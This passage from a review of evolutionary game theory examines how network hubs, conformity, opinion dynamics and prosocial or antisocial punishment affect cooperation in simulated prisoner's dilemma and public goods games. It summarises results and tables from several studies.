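When payoffs are simply summed, a hub earns far more than its ordinary neighbours whether it cooperates or defects. With a cost per link, both kinds of hub earn less than even a four-link player who meets only defectors and loses 2, so the hubs copy their neighbours. Under the mutual fine, a cooperating hub surrounded mostly by defectors pays so many fines that nobody would copy it, while a defecting hub in the same position is still the richest player around. If the early rounds leave most players defecting, fines would therefore probably weaken cooperating hubs when they matter most.

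Limiting the total a hub can give strengthens it, although deducting payoff for each of its links weakens it. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, kept summed payoffs but gave each cooperator a fixed amount to contribute, which it split evenly over its links. A cooperating hub then gave little to each neighbour and still received benefits from all of them. Cooperation was much more common than when cooperators gave the full amount in every game, and it survived in networks with about four times as many links per player.

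Whether people with more connections should earn more in a model depends on the activity. A shopkeeper with 200 customers earns more than one with four, but a person with 200 acquaintances can't give each of them as much time as someone with four can. All of these models also assume that people copy high earners. *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* found that networks with a few highly connected members did not increase cooperation among real players.

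### A public goods game with individual weights

Manfredi and colleagues compared their ring and small-world network with a scale-free one, again giving each player its own fixed weights on payoffs and conformity. For each setting they made 30 runs on each of ten networks, with an average of four links per player. They drew the weights at random from three distributions, in which conformity counted on average for about 9, 50 and 91 per cent of a player's decision. The table shows the average final percentage of cooperators for these distributions, labelled weak, even and strong conformity.

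| Network | r | No conformity | Weak | Even | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 70 | 81 | 87 | 100 |
| Ring | 4 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small-world | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Small-world | 4 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Scale-free | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Scale-free | 3 | 70 | 68 | 33 | 43 |
| Scale-free | 4 | 100 | 100 | 71 | 49 |
| Scale-free | 5 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 54 |

On the ring at r = 4, cooperation rises from 98 to 100 per cent because conformity converts the isolated defectors that payoffs alone never convert. A lone defector earns 16 and its best-paid neighbour 12.6, but with an average weight of 9 per cent on conformity, the defector switches about once in 14 rounds. The ring figures for r = 3 need some caution, because Manfredi and colleagues report an impossible standard deviation of 0.374 for the setting in which cooperation averaged 100 per cent.

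On small-world networks the averages barely changed, but strong conformity led a few runs to outcomes that payoffs alone would not have produced. At r = 3, about 3 per cent of runs ended in full cooperation, and at r = 4, about 1 per cent ended in full defection.

On the scale-free network, every run with conformity ended in full cooperation or full defection, so each average is the share of runs that cooperators won. Weak conformity hardly changed that share, while equal weights more than halved it at r = 3. The relative speed at which a hub and its neighbours copy each other can explain this. The table covers a cooperating hub whose neighbours are evenly split between cooperation and defection, and a neighbour with four links for whom this hub is the highest earner. It gives the average number of rounds each would take to copy the other's strategy, using the average weights.

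| Conformity | Rounds until the hub conforms to a defector | Rounds until the neighbour copies the hub for its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 44 | 4 |
| Even | 8 | 8 |
| Strong | 4 | 44 |

The hub has plenty of time to persuade its neighbours when conformity is weak, but when conformity is strong it changes sides long before its earnings can influence them.

Strong conformity made the outcome nearly independent of payoffs. Cooperators won 43, 49 and 54 per cent of runs as r rose from 3 to 5, and a fifth of runs at r = 2, where they otherwise always lost. About half of the runs at high r ended with nobody contributing, although cooperating should be easy on this network at those values. Each group consists of a player and its neighbours, and half of the groups centre on a player with two links, so those groups have only three members. At r = 4, a player who puts one unit into such a group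 gets 1.33 back.

On the ring, with the same strong conformity, cooperators won every run at r = 3 and none at r = 2. This is probably because clusters on a ring grow or shrink at their edges over many rounds, which gives small payoff differences time to add up, whereas a few hubs on a scale-free network can determine the outcome early.

Without conformity, cooperation at r = 3 was 70 per cent on both the scale-free network and the ring. Manfredi and colleagues note that an advantage for scale-free networks found in earlier work tends to disappear when simulations run longer. In their game, conformity reduced cooperation on the scale-free network to well below the level on the ring.

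### The starting share

The simulations by Manfredi and colleagues and by Szolnoki and Perc start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, where small differences matter most. Peña and colleagues varied the starting share of cooperators on networks with eight links on average. On rings, conformity favoured cooperators even when they began as a minority. On scale-free networks, it could help them when they began as the majority but clearly harmed them when they did not, and raising their starting share from 45 to 55 per cent could reverse the outcome. The range of settings in which the same starting share could lead to either outcome was widest near 50 per cent.

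Manfredi and colleagues' results near 50 per cent under strong conformity therefore probably reflect the fact that half the players started as cooperators. If 60 per cent had started as cooperators, most of those runs would probably have ended in full cooperation, and with 40 per cent most would have ended in defection.

Uneven networks can make the outcome depend on the starting share of cooperators even without conformity. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, found that cooperators and defectors coexist on networks where everyone has the same number of links, while uneven networks turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem for the whole population. Pacheco and colleagues had found a critical share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads and below which it declines. In their game, a cooperator who meets a defector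 makes a loss. In the weak game, where the cooperator earns nothing, Masuda found that the final level of cooperation depended little on the starting share as long as links were free. With conformity, it depends on the starting share in the weak game too.

### Which players conform

In the simulations above, hubs are as likely to conform as anyone else. In *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016), Szolnoki and Perc compared choosing the conformists at random, with a preference for players with many links, and with a preference for players with few. They used scale-free networks of 10,000 players with four links on average, set b = 1.1, averaged each player's payoff over its links and made 5,000 runs for each setting.

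Cooperation was highest when the poorly connected players conformed. When the hubs conformed, cooperation was lower than with randomly chosen conformists, and most of the benefit of conformity disappeared. Choosing conformists by "collective influence", a measure of how important a player's position is to the network, reduced cooperation as much as choosing them by number of links. The order was the same on random networks, where the numbers of links vary much less. When 70 per cent of players were conformists, chosen from the poorly connected, cooperation also survived in games with a negative sucker's payoff, where it was almost absent without conformists.

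Averaging payoffs removes a hub's advantage in earnings, but a hub still has many more neighbours who might copy it. If those neighbours conform, a change in the hub's strategy switches many of them at once and produces large clusters that share a strategy. In these clusters, players who follow payoffs can see the gains from cooperating. A hub that conforms adopts a strategy only after most of its neighbours have, and each of those neighbours influences only a few other players.

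Szolnoki and Perc also tested this on a square lattice of 640,000 players, all with the same number of links, by giving a small minority a much greater ability to pass on their strategy. At intermediate shares of conformists, cooperation was again higher when the less influential players conformed. At very low and very high shares, it made no difference who conformed.

Keeping hubs from conforming is the change most likely to make conformity helpful on uneven networks, because it also works when payoffs add up over links. It removes the weakness that Peña and colleagues identified, and it should matter most in Manfredi and colleagues' game, where hubs, like everyone else, received their weights at random.

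The behaviour of hubs also affects cooperation when players do not follow simple copying rules. *NetworkGames* (2025) placed language-model agents with assigned personality types on a scale-free network. Baseline cooperation was 43.8 per cent. Giving the best-connected tenth of agents a sociable type raised it to 67.5 per cent, and giving them a commanding, calculating type lowered it to 28.0 per cent.

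## Models that separate what players think from what they do

The models described so far record only what a player does, so social pressure can act only on that. Someone who gives in to the neighbours and defects becomes exactly like any other defector. But real people often do one thing while preferring another. Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks*, cite a study of Princeton undergraduates in the 1990s. Most of the students privately opposed heavy drinking but believed that the others approved of it, and they drank more than they were comfortable with. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

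In a social dilemma, a player may favour cooperation but still defect because defecting has a higher payoff. Modellers therefore give each player an opinion as well as an action. The opinion can change when others share their views, and it can persist after the player's behaviour changes, so a population of defectors may be closer to cooperating than it looks.

### Opinions that set the chance of cooperating

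In *Influence of opinion dynamics on the evolution of games*, Gargiulo and Ramasco (2012) gave each player an opinion between −1 and 1 about which strategy works best. A player with opinion φ cooperates with probability (1 + φ)/2, so a player at 0.2 cooperates 60 per cent of the time and a player at −1 always defects.

Opinions change by bounded confidence. After a round of the game, a player picks a random neighbour and moves halfway towards that neighbour's opinion if their opinions differ by less than a limit ε. Gargiulo and Ramasco added a second condition, that the neighbour must have earned at least as much as the player. With ε = 0.5, a player at 0.2 who meets an equally successful neighbour at −0.2 moves to 0. The player ignores a neighbour at −0.6, however much that neighbour earned.

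In their game, a group shares one unit of wealth. If everyone cooperates, they split it equally. Otherwise each defector first takes a portion d and the cooperators share what remains, but if the defectors' claims add up to more than one unit, nobody gets anything. In a group of five, a lone defector gets more than an equal share if d is above 0.2. At d = 0.4, a lone defector takes 0.4 and leaves each cooperator 0.15, while three defectors leave the group with nothing.

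Gargiulo and Ramasco simulated 5,000 players who met in random groups of five, with ε = 0.5, and compared three versions of the model. With the game alone, cooperators took over at d = 0.1, and defectors were the large majority at 0.4 and 0.8. With the opinion rule alone, players gathered into a few camps whose positions depended on the starting opinions. In the combined model, most players leaned towards the strategy with the higher payoff, but their opinions stayed spread out, and a small minority held the opposite view.

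The minority survives because of bounded confidence. Its members play against everyone but change their opinions only when they meet players with similar opinions, so they never learn from more successful players on the other side. When Gargiulo and Ramasco raised ε, the minority dissolved, and in the dilemma opinions gathered close to −1.

Cooperation therefore increases when players listen to fewer people, but this result depends on their starting opinions. When ε is close to zero, hardly anyone changes their mind. The starting opinions were spread evenly from −1 to 1, so about half of all choices would be cooperative whatever the payoffs. If most players had started out convinced that defecting works, the same rule would have preserved defection.

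Some of the remaining cooperation also comes from the game itself. At d = 0.8, a player in a group that already has one defector earns 0.05 by cooperating and nothing by defecting, because two defectors claim more than is available. With the average payoffs, the replicator equation settles at about 25 per cent cooperators for d = 0.8 and 27 per cent for d = 0.4. The game is therefore a milder dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma.

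Gargiulo and Ramasco compared a square lattice with random and scale-free networks of 1,000 players and found that network shape had little effect on the share of cooperators. The differences appeared mainly in the opinions. Players with similar views formed clusters on the lattice, and well-connected players leaned further towards defection. The small effect on cooperation agrees with the laboratory experiments they cite. The game may also be part of the reason, since each round has one unit to share however many people take part. When payoffs add up over links, hubs promote cooperation by earning far more than their neighbours, which they cannot do in this game. A check with 10,000 players showed slower changes but the same main results.

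When 5 per cent of the players were extremists who always cooperated or always defected, the share of cooperators shifted only slightly, by roughly what the extremists' own choices would account for. If the other players cooperate 30 per cent of the time, for example, replacing one in twenty of them with a permanent cooperator adds 3.5 percentage points. The distribution of opinions changed much more, especially when the extremists were defectors. Bounded confidence limits how far extremists can spread their views. With ε = 0.5, a permanent cooperator at φ = 1 can influence only players with φ above 0.5, who already cooperate more than three-quarters of the time.

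### Copying a random neighbour as well as a successful one

In Gargiulo and Ramasco's model, players still learn only from those who earn at least as much as they do. In Vilone and colleagues' model, players have no opinion separate from their strategy. With probability q, a player copies a random neighbour regardless of earnings, as in the voter model. Otherwise it copies its highest-earning neighbour, if that neighbour earns more than it does.

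Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2012), in *Social and strategic imitation*, first tried mixing random copying with copying the best earner in a coordination game, where two neighbours earn 1 each if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise. On a square lattice, players who copy only the best earner get stuck in patches with different options, but adding any amount of random copying eventually leads everyone to agree. On random and scale-free networks, neither rule alone produces agreement in a large population, because random copying keeps the options mixed and copying the best earner freezes them in place. Together, the two rules lead to full agreement in a time that does not grow with the population.

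To explain this, Vilone and colleagues analysed a population of tightly knit groups with some links between them. Random copying pulls the mix of options in each group towards the population average, while copying the best earner pulls each group towards whichever option most of its members already use. The two processes can both stop only when everyone in the population has chosen the same option.

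Agreement is fastest at one intermediate value of q. When q is close to 1, nearly all copying is random, and the last disagreements disappear at a rate proportional to 1 − q. Reducing them tenfold takes about 23 time steps at q = 0.9 and about 230 at q = 0.99.

Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014), in *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, applied the same mixture to a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.4, where, unlike in a coordination game, it matters which option wins. They varied P, the payoff each player gets when both defect, from 0 to 0.5, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. A higher P makes defecting more attractive. The networks had 3,000 players, with about five or eight links each on the random networks and about five on the scale-free one.

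For most settings, each run ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. Cooperators won mainly when P was small. At P = 0.05, a little random copying (q) raised cooperation slightly, but further increases in q reduced it towards zero. Cooperation survived over a wider range of settings when players had fewer links.

When P was low and q was high, neither strategy won. At P = 0.05, the time to reach agreement grew exponentially with population size, doubling with roughly every 220 extra players on random networks and every 180 on scale-free ones. A large population would therefore stay mixed indefinitely.

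The type of network mattered little, and the range of settings that favoured cooperation was only slightly larger on the scale-free network. Peña and colleagues found that conformity often harmed cooperation on scale-free networks, but their players copied one random neighbour when they followed payoffs. Players in this model copied their best-earning neighbour, so a successful hub's neighbours can copy it much faster.

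The outcome depended heavily on the payoff-based rule. When Vilone and colleagues had players compare payoffs with a single random neighbour, cooperators won at most 15 per cent of runs, and random copying reduced their chances. When players copied neighbours with a probability proportional to the neighbours' earnings, either strategy could win, with a slight advantage for defectors. Majority copying helps cooperators on a lattice by straightening borders, which random copying does not do. Vilone and colleagues describe random copying as noise that acts only where a cooperator meets a defector. It seems to help when players would otherwise be stuck copying the same best earner.

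With q = 0.3, the simulated players at first behaved much like people in laboratory games, who are more likely to keep cooperating when more of their neighbours do. But the simulation then reached full cooperation, which does not happen in the laboratory. Vilone and colleagues chose q = 0.3 because people seemed to copy their best-paid neighbour in up to about 70 per cent of cases. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* and *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* warn that such figures overstate how often people imitate.

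### When opinions outweigh payoffs

In *Tuning Cooperative Behavior in Games with Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Park, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2021), a player's opinion of a strategy improves when the strategy earns more and when other players appear to favour it. A parameter called attention sets how much other players' opinions count. Each player's influence levels off as their opinion gets stronger, so a strong supporter of cooperation has only a little more influence than a moderate one. Players are then more likely to choose the strategy they think better of.

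Park and colleagues showed that mutual defection is always stable in their prisoner's dilemma and public goods game. Mutual cooperation is also stable if attention is high enough. In a two-player game, this requires the pull of the other player's opinion to exceed the gain from defecting. With a pull of 20 points and a gain of 25, both players always ended up defecting. When the gain was smaller, they kept cooperating if both favoured it enough at the start. A player who favoured cooperation could also win over a mildly unwilling partner, but if the partner was strongly unwilling, both ended up defecting.

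They also simulated a public goods game with 20 players and a multiplication factor of 2, so each unit contributed returned only 0.1 to the contributor. Players saw one another's opinions through a random network. More of them cooperated when they had more links and when their initial opinions were more favourable to cooperation. With few links, even players who began in favour of cooperation turned to defection. On lattices, by contrast, having few neighbours helps cooperators. Raising the amount at stake also reduced cooperation, because the gain from defecting is 0.9 times the stake while the influence of other players' opinions stays the same.

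In this model, acting a certain way does not change a player's opinion unless it changes the payoffs. Aghbolagh and colleagues added that influence by building on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where a person's fixed starting view is called a prejudice. If $y_i$ is person i's opinion, $u_i$ the prejudice, $\gamma_i$ the attachment to it, and $v_{ij}$ the share of attention that i gives to j, the opinion changes as

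$$y_i(t+1) = (1-\gamma_i)\sum_j v_{ij}\,y_j(t) + \gamma_i u_i.$$

If two people listen only to each other and have prejudices of 0 and 1, with γ = 0.5, their opinions settle at 1/3 and 2/3, so they never agree. With γ = 0, the model reduces to DeGroot's repeated averaging.

The same rule follows if people choose the opinion that minimises a weighted sum of its squared distances from their neighbours' opinions and from their own prejudice. A player's payoff in a game can therefore include this sum, with a minus sign. Aghbolagh and colleagues combined it with the payoff from a coordination game and a penalty for acting against one's opinion. Each player chooses the action and opinion that together give the highest payoff, given what the others currently do and think.

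This process always settles if all players have the same parameters, influence runs equally in both directions, each player gives some weight to its own current action, and everyone updates regularly. The proof uses a quantity that rises by at least a fixed amount whenever someone changes their action. This quantity has an upper limit, so actions can change only finitely many times, and the opinions converge after the last change. The population can settle into two opposed camps, each with opinions that support its own actions.

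Aghbolagh and colleagues also used the model to imitate the Princeton study, with 25 simulated women and 25 simulated men. The men gave more weight than the women to what others did and less to their own prejudices. The men's opinions moved towards the heavy-drinking norm, while the women mostly kept their private views but still followed the norm, much as the study had reported. Because the researchers chose the parameters to match the study's account of men and women, the simulation shows that the model can produce this pattern but does not test whether the explanation is right.

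Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents*, extended the model to people who prefer to act differently from their neighbours, such as drivers choosing the less crowded of two roads. They proved that a population made up only of such people also settles. Neither paper covers a social dilemma.

### A public goods game with opinions

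Davidson, Zino and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas*, replaced the coordination game with a public goods game. All n players share one public good, while opinions spread over a network. Each player takes an action $a_i$, which is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and holds an opinion $y_i$ between 0 (fully supports defecting) and 1 (fully supports cooperating). If prejudices are left out, as they are in the main results, the player's total payoff is

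$$w_g\,\pi_i \;-\; \frac{w_o}{2}\sum_j v_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{w_c}{2}(a_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $\pi_i$ is what the player earns in the public goods game. The weights $w_g$, $w_o$ and $w_c$ add up to 1. They measure how much the player cares about the game, about agreeing with its neighbours and about being consistent.

Suppose a player's neighbours have an average opinion m, weighted by how much the player listens to each of them. The player's best opinion is then a compromise between m and its own action:

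$$y_i = \frac{w_o m + w_c a_i}{w_o+w_c}.$$

A defector whose neighbours fully support cooperation can therefore hold a favourable opinion of it. With $w_o$ = 0.5 and $w_c$ = 0.1, that opinion is 0.83.

A compromise still costs something, and the cost is larger when the action is further from what the neighbours think. Cooperating costs the player $w_g(1 - r/n)$ in the game, because it gives up one unit and gets back only r/n. Comparing the total payoffs of the two actions shows that the player cooperates when

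$$\frac{w_o w_c}{w_o+w_c}\left(m-\tfrac12\right) > w_g\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right).$$

The fraction on the left is small if either weight is small. Neighbours' opinions don't affect the actions of players who don't care about agreeing with their neighbours or who are comfortable acting against their own views.

If everyone supports defecting, m is 0 and the left side is negative, so universal defection is always an equilibrium, meaning a state in which no player gains by changing alone. If everyone supports cooperating, m is 1, and universal cooperation is also an equilibrium if every player satisfies

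$$\frac{w_o w_c}{w_o+w_c} > 2w_g\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right).$$

With equal weights of 1/3, the left side is 1/6 and the right side is (2/3)(1 − r/n), so r/n must be above 0.75. Each unit contributed must therefore return more than three-quarters of a unit to the contributor. In the five-player game with r = 3, r/n is only 0.6, and a 20-player game would need an r above 15.

The first column of results in the table below gives the highest weight that players can put on the game with universal cooperation still an equilibrium. It assumes that they divide the remaining weight equally between agreement and consistency, which is the most favourable split. The second column gives the average support for cooperation that a player needs among its neighbours before it cooperates, when the weights are 0.2 on the game and 0.4 each on agreement and consistency.

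| Return to the contributor per unit, r/n | Weight on the game must be below | Neighbours' average opinion must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | no opinion is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | no opinion is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In a large population that shares one public good, r/n is usually close to zero, and the limit on the weight is then about 0.11. Social influence can therefore sustain cooperation only if people care very little about what they personally earn. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate the weights from data, so the model doesn't show whether real people meet this condition.

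Davidson and colleagues proved that when the inequality fails for every player, the population ends in universal defection from any starting state, as long as the network is connected and influence is equal in both directions. Everyone defects once each player has had a turn, and support for cooperation then fades to zero. With equal weights, a player's opinion becomes half its neighbours' average at each update.

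A population can therefore go on defecting unanimously while favouring cooperation only if its players have prejudices. Suppose that r/n = 0.6, the weights are 0.4 on the game, 0.5 on agreement and 0.1 on consistency, and everyone has a prejudice of 1 with an attachment of 0.5. If everyone defects, their opinions settle at about 0.71, yet nobody gains by cooperating. The Princeton study found the same kind of unpopular behaviour, but here players don't misjudge what the others think, and they defect because it is to their advantage. Davidson and colleagues leave the general effect of prejudices to later work.

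### Which starting opinions lead to cooperation

Players' starting actions don't affect the outcome in this model, because the condition for cooperating depends only on opinions. Davidson and colleagues suspect this is because a contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff however many others contribute. In the other dilemma models with two stable outcomes, the starting share of cooperators usually has a large effect.

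When players have identical weights, each cooperates if its neighbours' support is above a threshold. If every opinion starts above this threshold, everyone who updates cooperates and takes an opinion at least as high as its neighbours' average, so the population moves to full cooperation. If every opinion starts below it, the population moves to full defection. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and r/n = 0.75, the threshold is 0.75. The threshold is always above one half, as is the share of cooperators that the mutual fine requires in an unstructured population.

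When opinions start on both sides of the threshold, the outcome depends on the network and the order in which players update. Davidson and colleagues have not established how many of these starting states lead to cooperation, or when cooperators and defectors can coexist in equilibrium. The process settled in extensive simulations, but they have not proved that it always does. Their conditions also don't cover cases where only some players satisfy the inequality for cooperation.

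A few people who never change their minds can move a population past the threshold. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) reports a simulation of a closely related public goods model in which a committed minority kept sharing opinions in favour of cooperation and eventually changed what the others did. According to the paper, there has been little analysis of the model in public goods games.

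Davidson and colleagues' condition indicates roughly how large such a minority would need to be. If everyone else defects and the committed supporters make up the same share of every player's neighbours, that share must be about 43 per cent with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and r/n = 0.9. If players care less about the game and more about agreement, with weights of 0.1, 0.75 and 0.15, about 19 per cent is enough. Once the others have switched to cooperating and come to support it, cooperation lasts even if the committed supporters become ordinary players.

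Gargiulo and Ramasco's extremists had much less effect, but they made up only 5 per cent of the population, and players ignored anyone whose opinion was too far from their own. In Davidson and colleagues' model, people listen to all their contacts however much they disagree, which makes it much easier for a committed minority to succeed.

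## Simulations in which punishing and conforming must themselves survive

A committed minority can move a population because its members never change their minds. The simulations of fines and conformists similarly assume either that all players fine those who differ from them or that a fixed share of players keep conforming however little they earn, although people can stop punishing or conforming.

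Players give up fining more easily than conforming because fining lowers their own payoff. When players copy those who earn more, second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the fining to others, replace the punishers. Defectors then replace the free riders, and in an unstructured population everyone eventually defects.

### How clusters protect punishers

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, made punishing a strategy that players can copy or drop. Equal numbers of players on their square lattice start as cooperators who never punish, defectors who never punish, cooperators who fine defectors, and defectors who fine other defectors. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, as in Yang and Chen's public goods game. In each group, a punisher takes α/4 from every other player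 who defects and loses k/4 for each one it fines. A defector therefore loses α in a group where the other four all punish it.

Without punishment, cooperators in this game die out when r is below 3.74. In a companion paper, *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, the same four researchers (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) mapped the outcomes at r = 3.5. With a small fine, everyone ends up defecting. At moderate costs, a larger fine lets punishing cooperators survive among the defectors, and a still larger one lets them take over the lattice. When k is above 0.51, the population jumps straight from full defection to full cooperation as the fine increases. Cooperators who do not punish never survive at this r, whatever the fine and the cost.

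The punishers win without having to beat the free riders (cooperators who do not punish) directly. Defectors first spread over most of the lattice, leaving small islands of cooperators, some of whom punish. Inside an island there is nobody to fine, so both kinds of cooperator earn the same and copy each other at random, as in the voter model. Because the islands are small, one kind soon disappears from each, and punishers and free riders then compete with the defectors separately. The free riders lose ground to the defectors, which the punishers then take over.

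The payoffs at a step in the border show why punishers do better there. The cooperator at the corner and the defector beside it each meet ten players of the other strategy across their five groups, counting repeats. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is r − 5 if cooperators do not punish, and r − 5 + 2.5(α − k) if they do. With r = 3.5, α = 0.8 and k = 0.1, punishing turns a deficit of 1.5 into a lead of 0.25. A cooperator alone with four defectors loses only k by fining them here, compared with 4α in Chen and colleagues' simulations, where a larger fine hurt cooperators.

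The winner can take a long time to emerge. In one run that Helbing and colleagues illustrate, cooperators who don't punish were ahead after 100 rounds but later disappeared. If the fine is high relative to the cost of imposing it, defectors vanish before these free riders do, and the two kinds of cooperator then earn the same everywhere. Helbing and colleagues still expect the punishers to win, because they are the majority by then. Under voter-model copying, however, the majority is likely but not certain to win.

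Occasional random switches of strategy remove most of this doubt. Helbing and colleagues started a lattice of 1,600 × 1,600 players with 60 per cent punishers, 40 per cent free riders and no defectors. Without random switches, the shares stayed almost the same for 10,000 rounds. They then let each player switch to a random strategy with a probability of one in a million per round, so two or three players on the whole lattice switched each round. A few defectors appeared and spread among the free riders, and punishers then replaced those defectors. If about one player in a hundred switches at random each round, clusters break up and defectors take over nearly the whole lattice.

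Punishers also displaced free riders in groups of up to 25, and small-world and random networks gave similar results when players had the same number of links as on the lattice. But their success depends on fining the defectors next to them. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) used a prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours, b = 1.2 and a loss of 0.2 for a cooperator who meets a defector. When each fine cost the punisher 0.03, players who fined their own neighbours came to dominate once the fine passed 0.12, and they eliminated defectors at 0.26.

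Wen and colleagues also let players fine their neighbours' neighbours instead. Cooperation appeared at a fine of 0.1, but as the fine rose further, free riders replaced the punishers. Cooperation returned only above 0.58. Fining a distant defector protects the players in between whether or not they punish, which probably explains why free riders regained the advantage.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperator-driven and defector-driven punishments*, modelled punishment through a shared fund. They found that networks favoured punishers partly because punishers and the cooperators who free-rode on their punishment benefited each other.

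### When a fine is too harsh

Whether a large fine backfires depends on who does the punishing. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) compares two smaller models at r = 3.8, where some cooperators survive without punishment. In each model, ordinary cooperators and defectors compete with one kind of punisher.

When the punishers are cooperators, more punishment leads to more cooperation. At a punishment cost of 0.1, the punishers abruptly replace the free riders once the fine is large enough. Defectors disappear at a fine of about 0.33, and raising it further changes nothing.

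When the punishers are defectors who fine other defectors, they can survive only beside cooperators, whom they exploit. They also keep ordinary defectors away from the cooperators, who lose to ordinary defectors when too few punishers are nearby. Cooperators and punishing defectors therefore depend on each other, and they spread together in a nearly constant ratio.

Defectors who punish others also fine each other, so a larger fine makes them rarer. When the cost of punishing is 0.01, ordinary defectors return once the fine passes about 2.2, and the punishing defectors disappear at about 3.9. The population is then the same as it would be with no fine.

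This limit matters little when all four strategies compete. Defectors who fine defectors usually die out quickly, except where the cost of punishing is very low (k below 0.013 at r = 3.5). A large enough fine always lets punishing cooperators win. The limit on useful fines under compulsory mutual punishment most likely comes instead from the loss of small clusters in the early rounds.

### When everyone may punish anyone

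All these punishers fine only defectors. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) proposes a way for them to become established without a network, by letting players stay out of the game. Players who stay out, called loners, receive a fixed payoff higher than a group of defectors earns but lower than a group of cooperators earns. Defectors then replace cooperators, loners replace defectors, and cooperators replace loners. If cooperators can fine defectors, the cycle stops at punishing cooperators.

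Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, removed the restriction on who may punish whom. A player cooperates, defects or stays out, and separately decides whether to fine cooperators, defectors and loners, which makes 3 × 8 = 24 strategies. Groups form at random in a finite population without a network. Rand and Nowak computed the long-run mixture for 100,000 random sets of payoffs and averaged the results:

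| Strategies available | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 34% |
| Only cooperators may punish, and only defectors | 87% |
| All 24 strategies | 34% |

With all 24 strategies available, each type can fine the one that would otherwise replace it. Cooperators can protect themselves from defectors this way, but loners can protect themselves from cooperators equally well. The cycle can stop at cooperators, defectors or loners. Punishment aimed at cooperators, most of it by loners, is about as common as punishment aimed at defectors.

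The result does not seem to depend on particular payoffs, because cooperators made up less than half of the population in more than 98 per cent of the payoff sets. In the sets where they exceeded 65 per cent, punishment was nearly harmless, with an average fine of 0.11 compared with 7.45 overall. In a version where nobody could stay out of the game, selection never favoured cooperation, and defectors who fine cooperators were always the most common type.

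Other forms of punishment do somewhat better without a network. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) also allowed every strategy and found that coordinated punishment can emerge, but only for limited periods, because defectors can coordinate against cooperators too. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, Salahshour (2021) had players contribute to punishing through a second public goods game, and punishment evolved without any other mechanism.

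### Antisocial punishment on a lattice

Rand and Nowak's players meet at random, so punishers cannot form clusters. Szolnoki and Perc (2017) put antisocial punishment on a square lattice in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*. Punishing cooperators fine all defectors and punishing defectors fine all cooperators, with the same fine and the same cost to the punisher. Ordinary cooperators and defectors fine nobody.

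At r = 3.8, antisocial punishment has almost no effect. When punishing costs 0.4, cooperators who punish replace those who don't at a fine of 0.23 and eliminate defectors at 0.36. Defectors who fine cooperators survive only in a tiny range of fines and costs.

At r = 3, no cooperators would survive without punishment. Szolnoki and Perc first ran the game with only the two punishing strategies, which made mutual punishment compulsory. Any cooperator and defector in the same group then reduced each other's payoffs by the same amount. Cooperation failed at every fine and cost of punishing.

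Adding the strategies that do not punish allowed punishing cooperators to take over the whole lattice. Near a cluster of punishing cooperators, ordinary and punishing defectors exploit the cooperators equally and pay the same fines, but only punishing defectors also bear the cost of fining others. Ordinary defectors therefore replace punishing defectors there. Punishing cooperators in turn beat the ordinary defectors, who do not fine them back. The cluster grows behind a thin, moving layer of ordinary defectors that separates it from the punishing defectors. Once the punishing defectors are gone, the punishing cooperators replace the remaining ordinary defectors too.

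To test this explanation, Szolnoki and Perc placed two clusters of punishing cooperators among punishing defectors on a lattice of 40,000 players. The large cluster had no protective layer and shrank, while the small one had a layer and grew. After 2,000 rounds, punishing cooperators occupied the whole lattice.

Raising the cost of punishment can help cooperators because it weakens punishing defectors relative to ordinary defectors, whom punishing cooperators can beat. At lower costs, punishing cooperators, punishing defectors and ordinary defectors can keep replacing one another in waves without any of them disappearing, and at very low costs punishing defectors win. If the cost is too high relative to the fine, both kinds of cooperator die out.

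The outcome also depends heavily on population size. In one run with 640,000 players, punishing cooperators nearly went extinct before one cluster of them began to grow. Near the boundaries between outcomes, even 36 million players could be too few, so Szolnoki and Perc had to start from prepared blocks of each strategy. Earlier work had found that antisocial punishment prevents cooperation on lattices, which they attribute to populations that were too small.

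Cooperators can also win when mutual or minority punishment is compulsory, so that defectors cannot stop fining them. Szolnoki and Perc's results suggest that giving defectors the choice would usually help cooperators further, because defectors stop fining when other defectors can exploit cooperators without paying to fine them.

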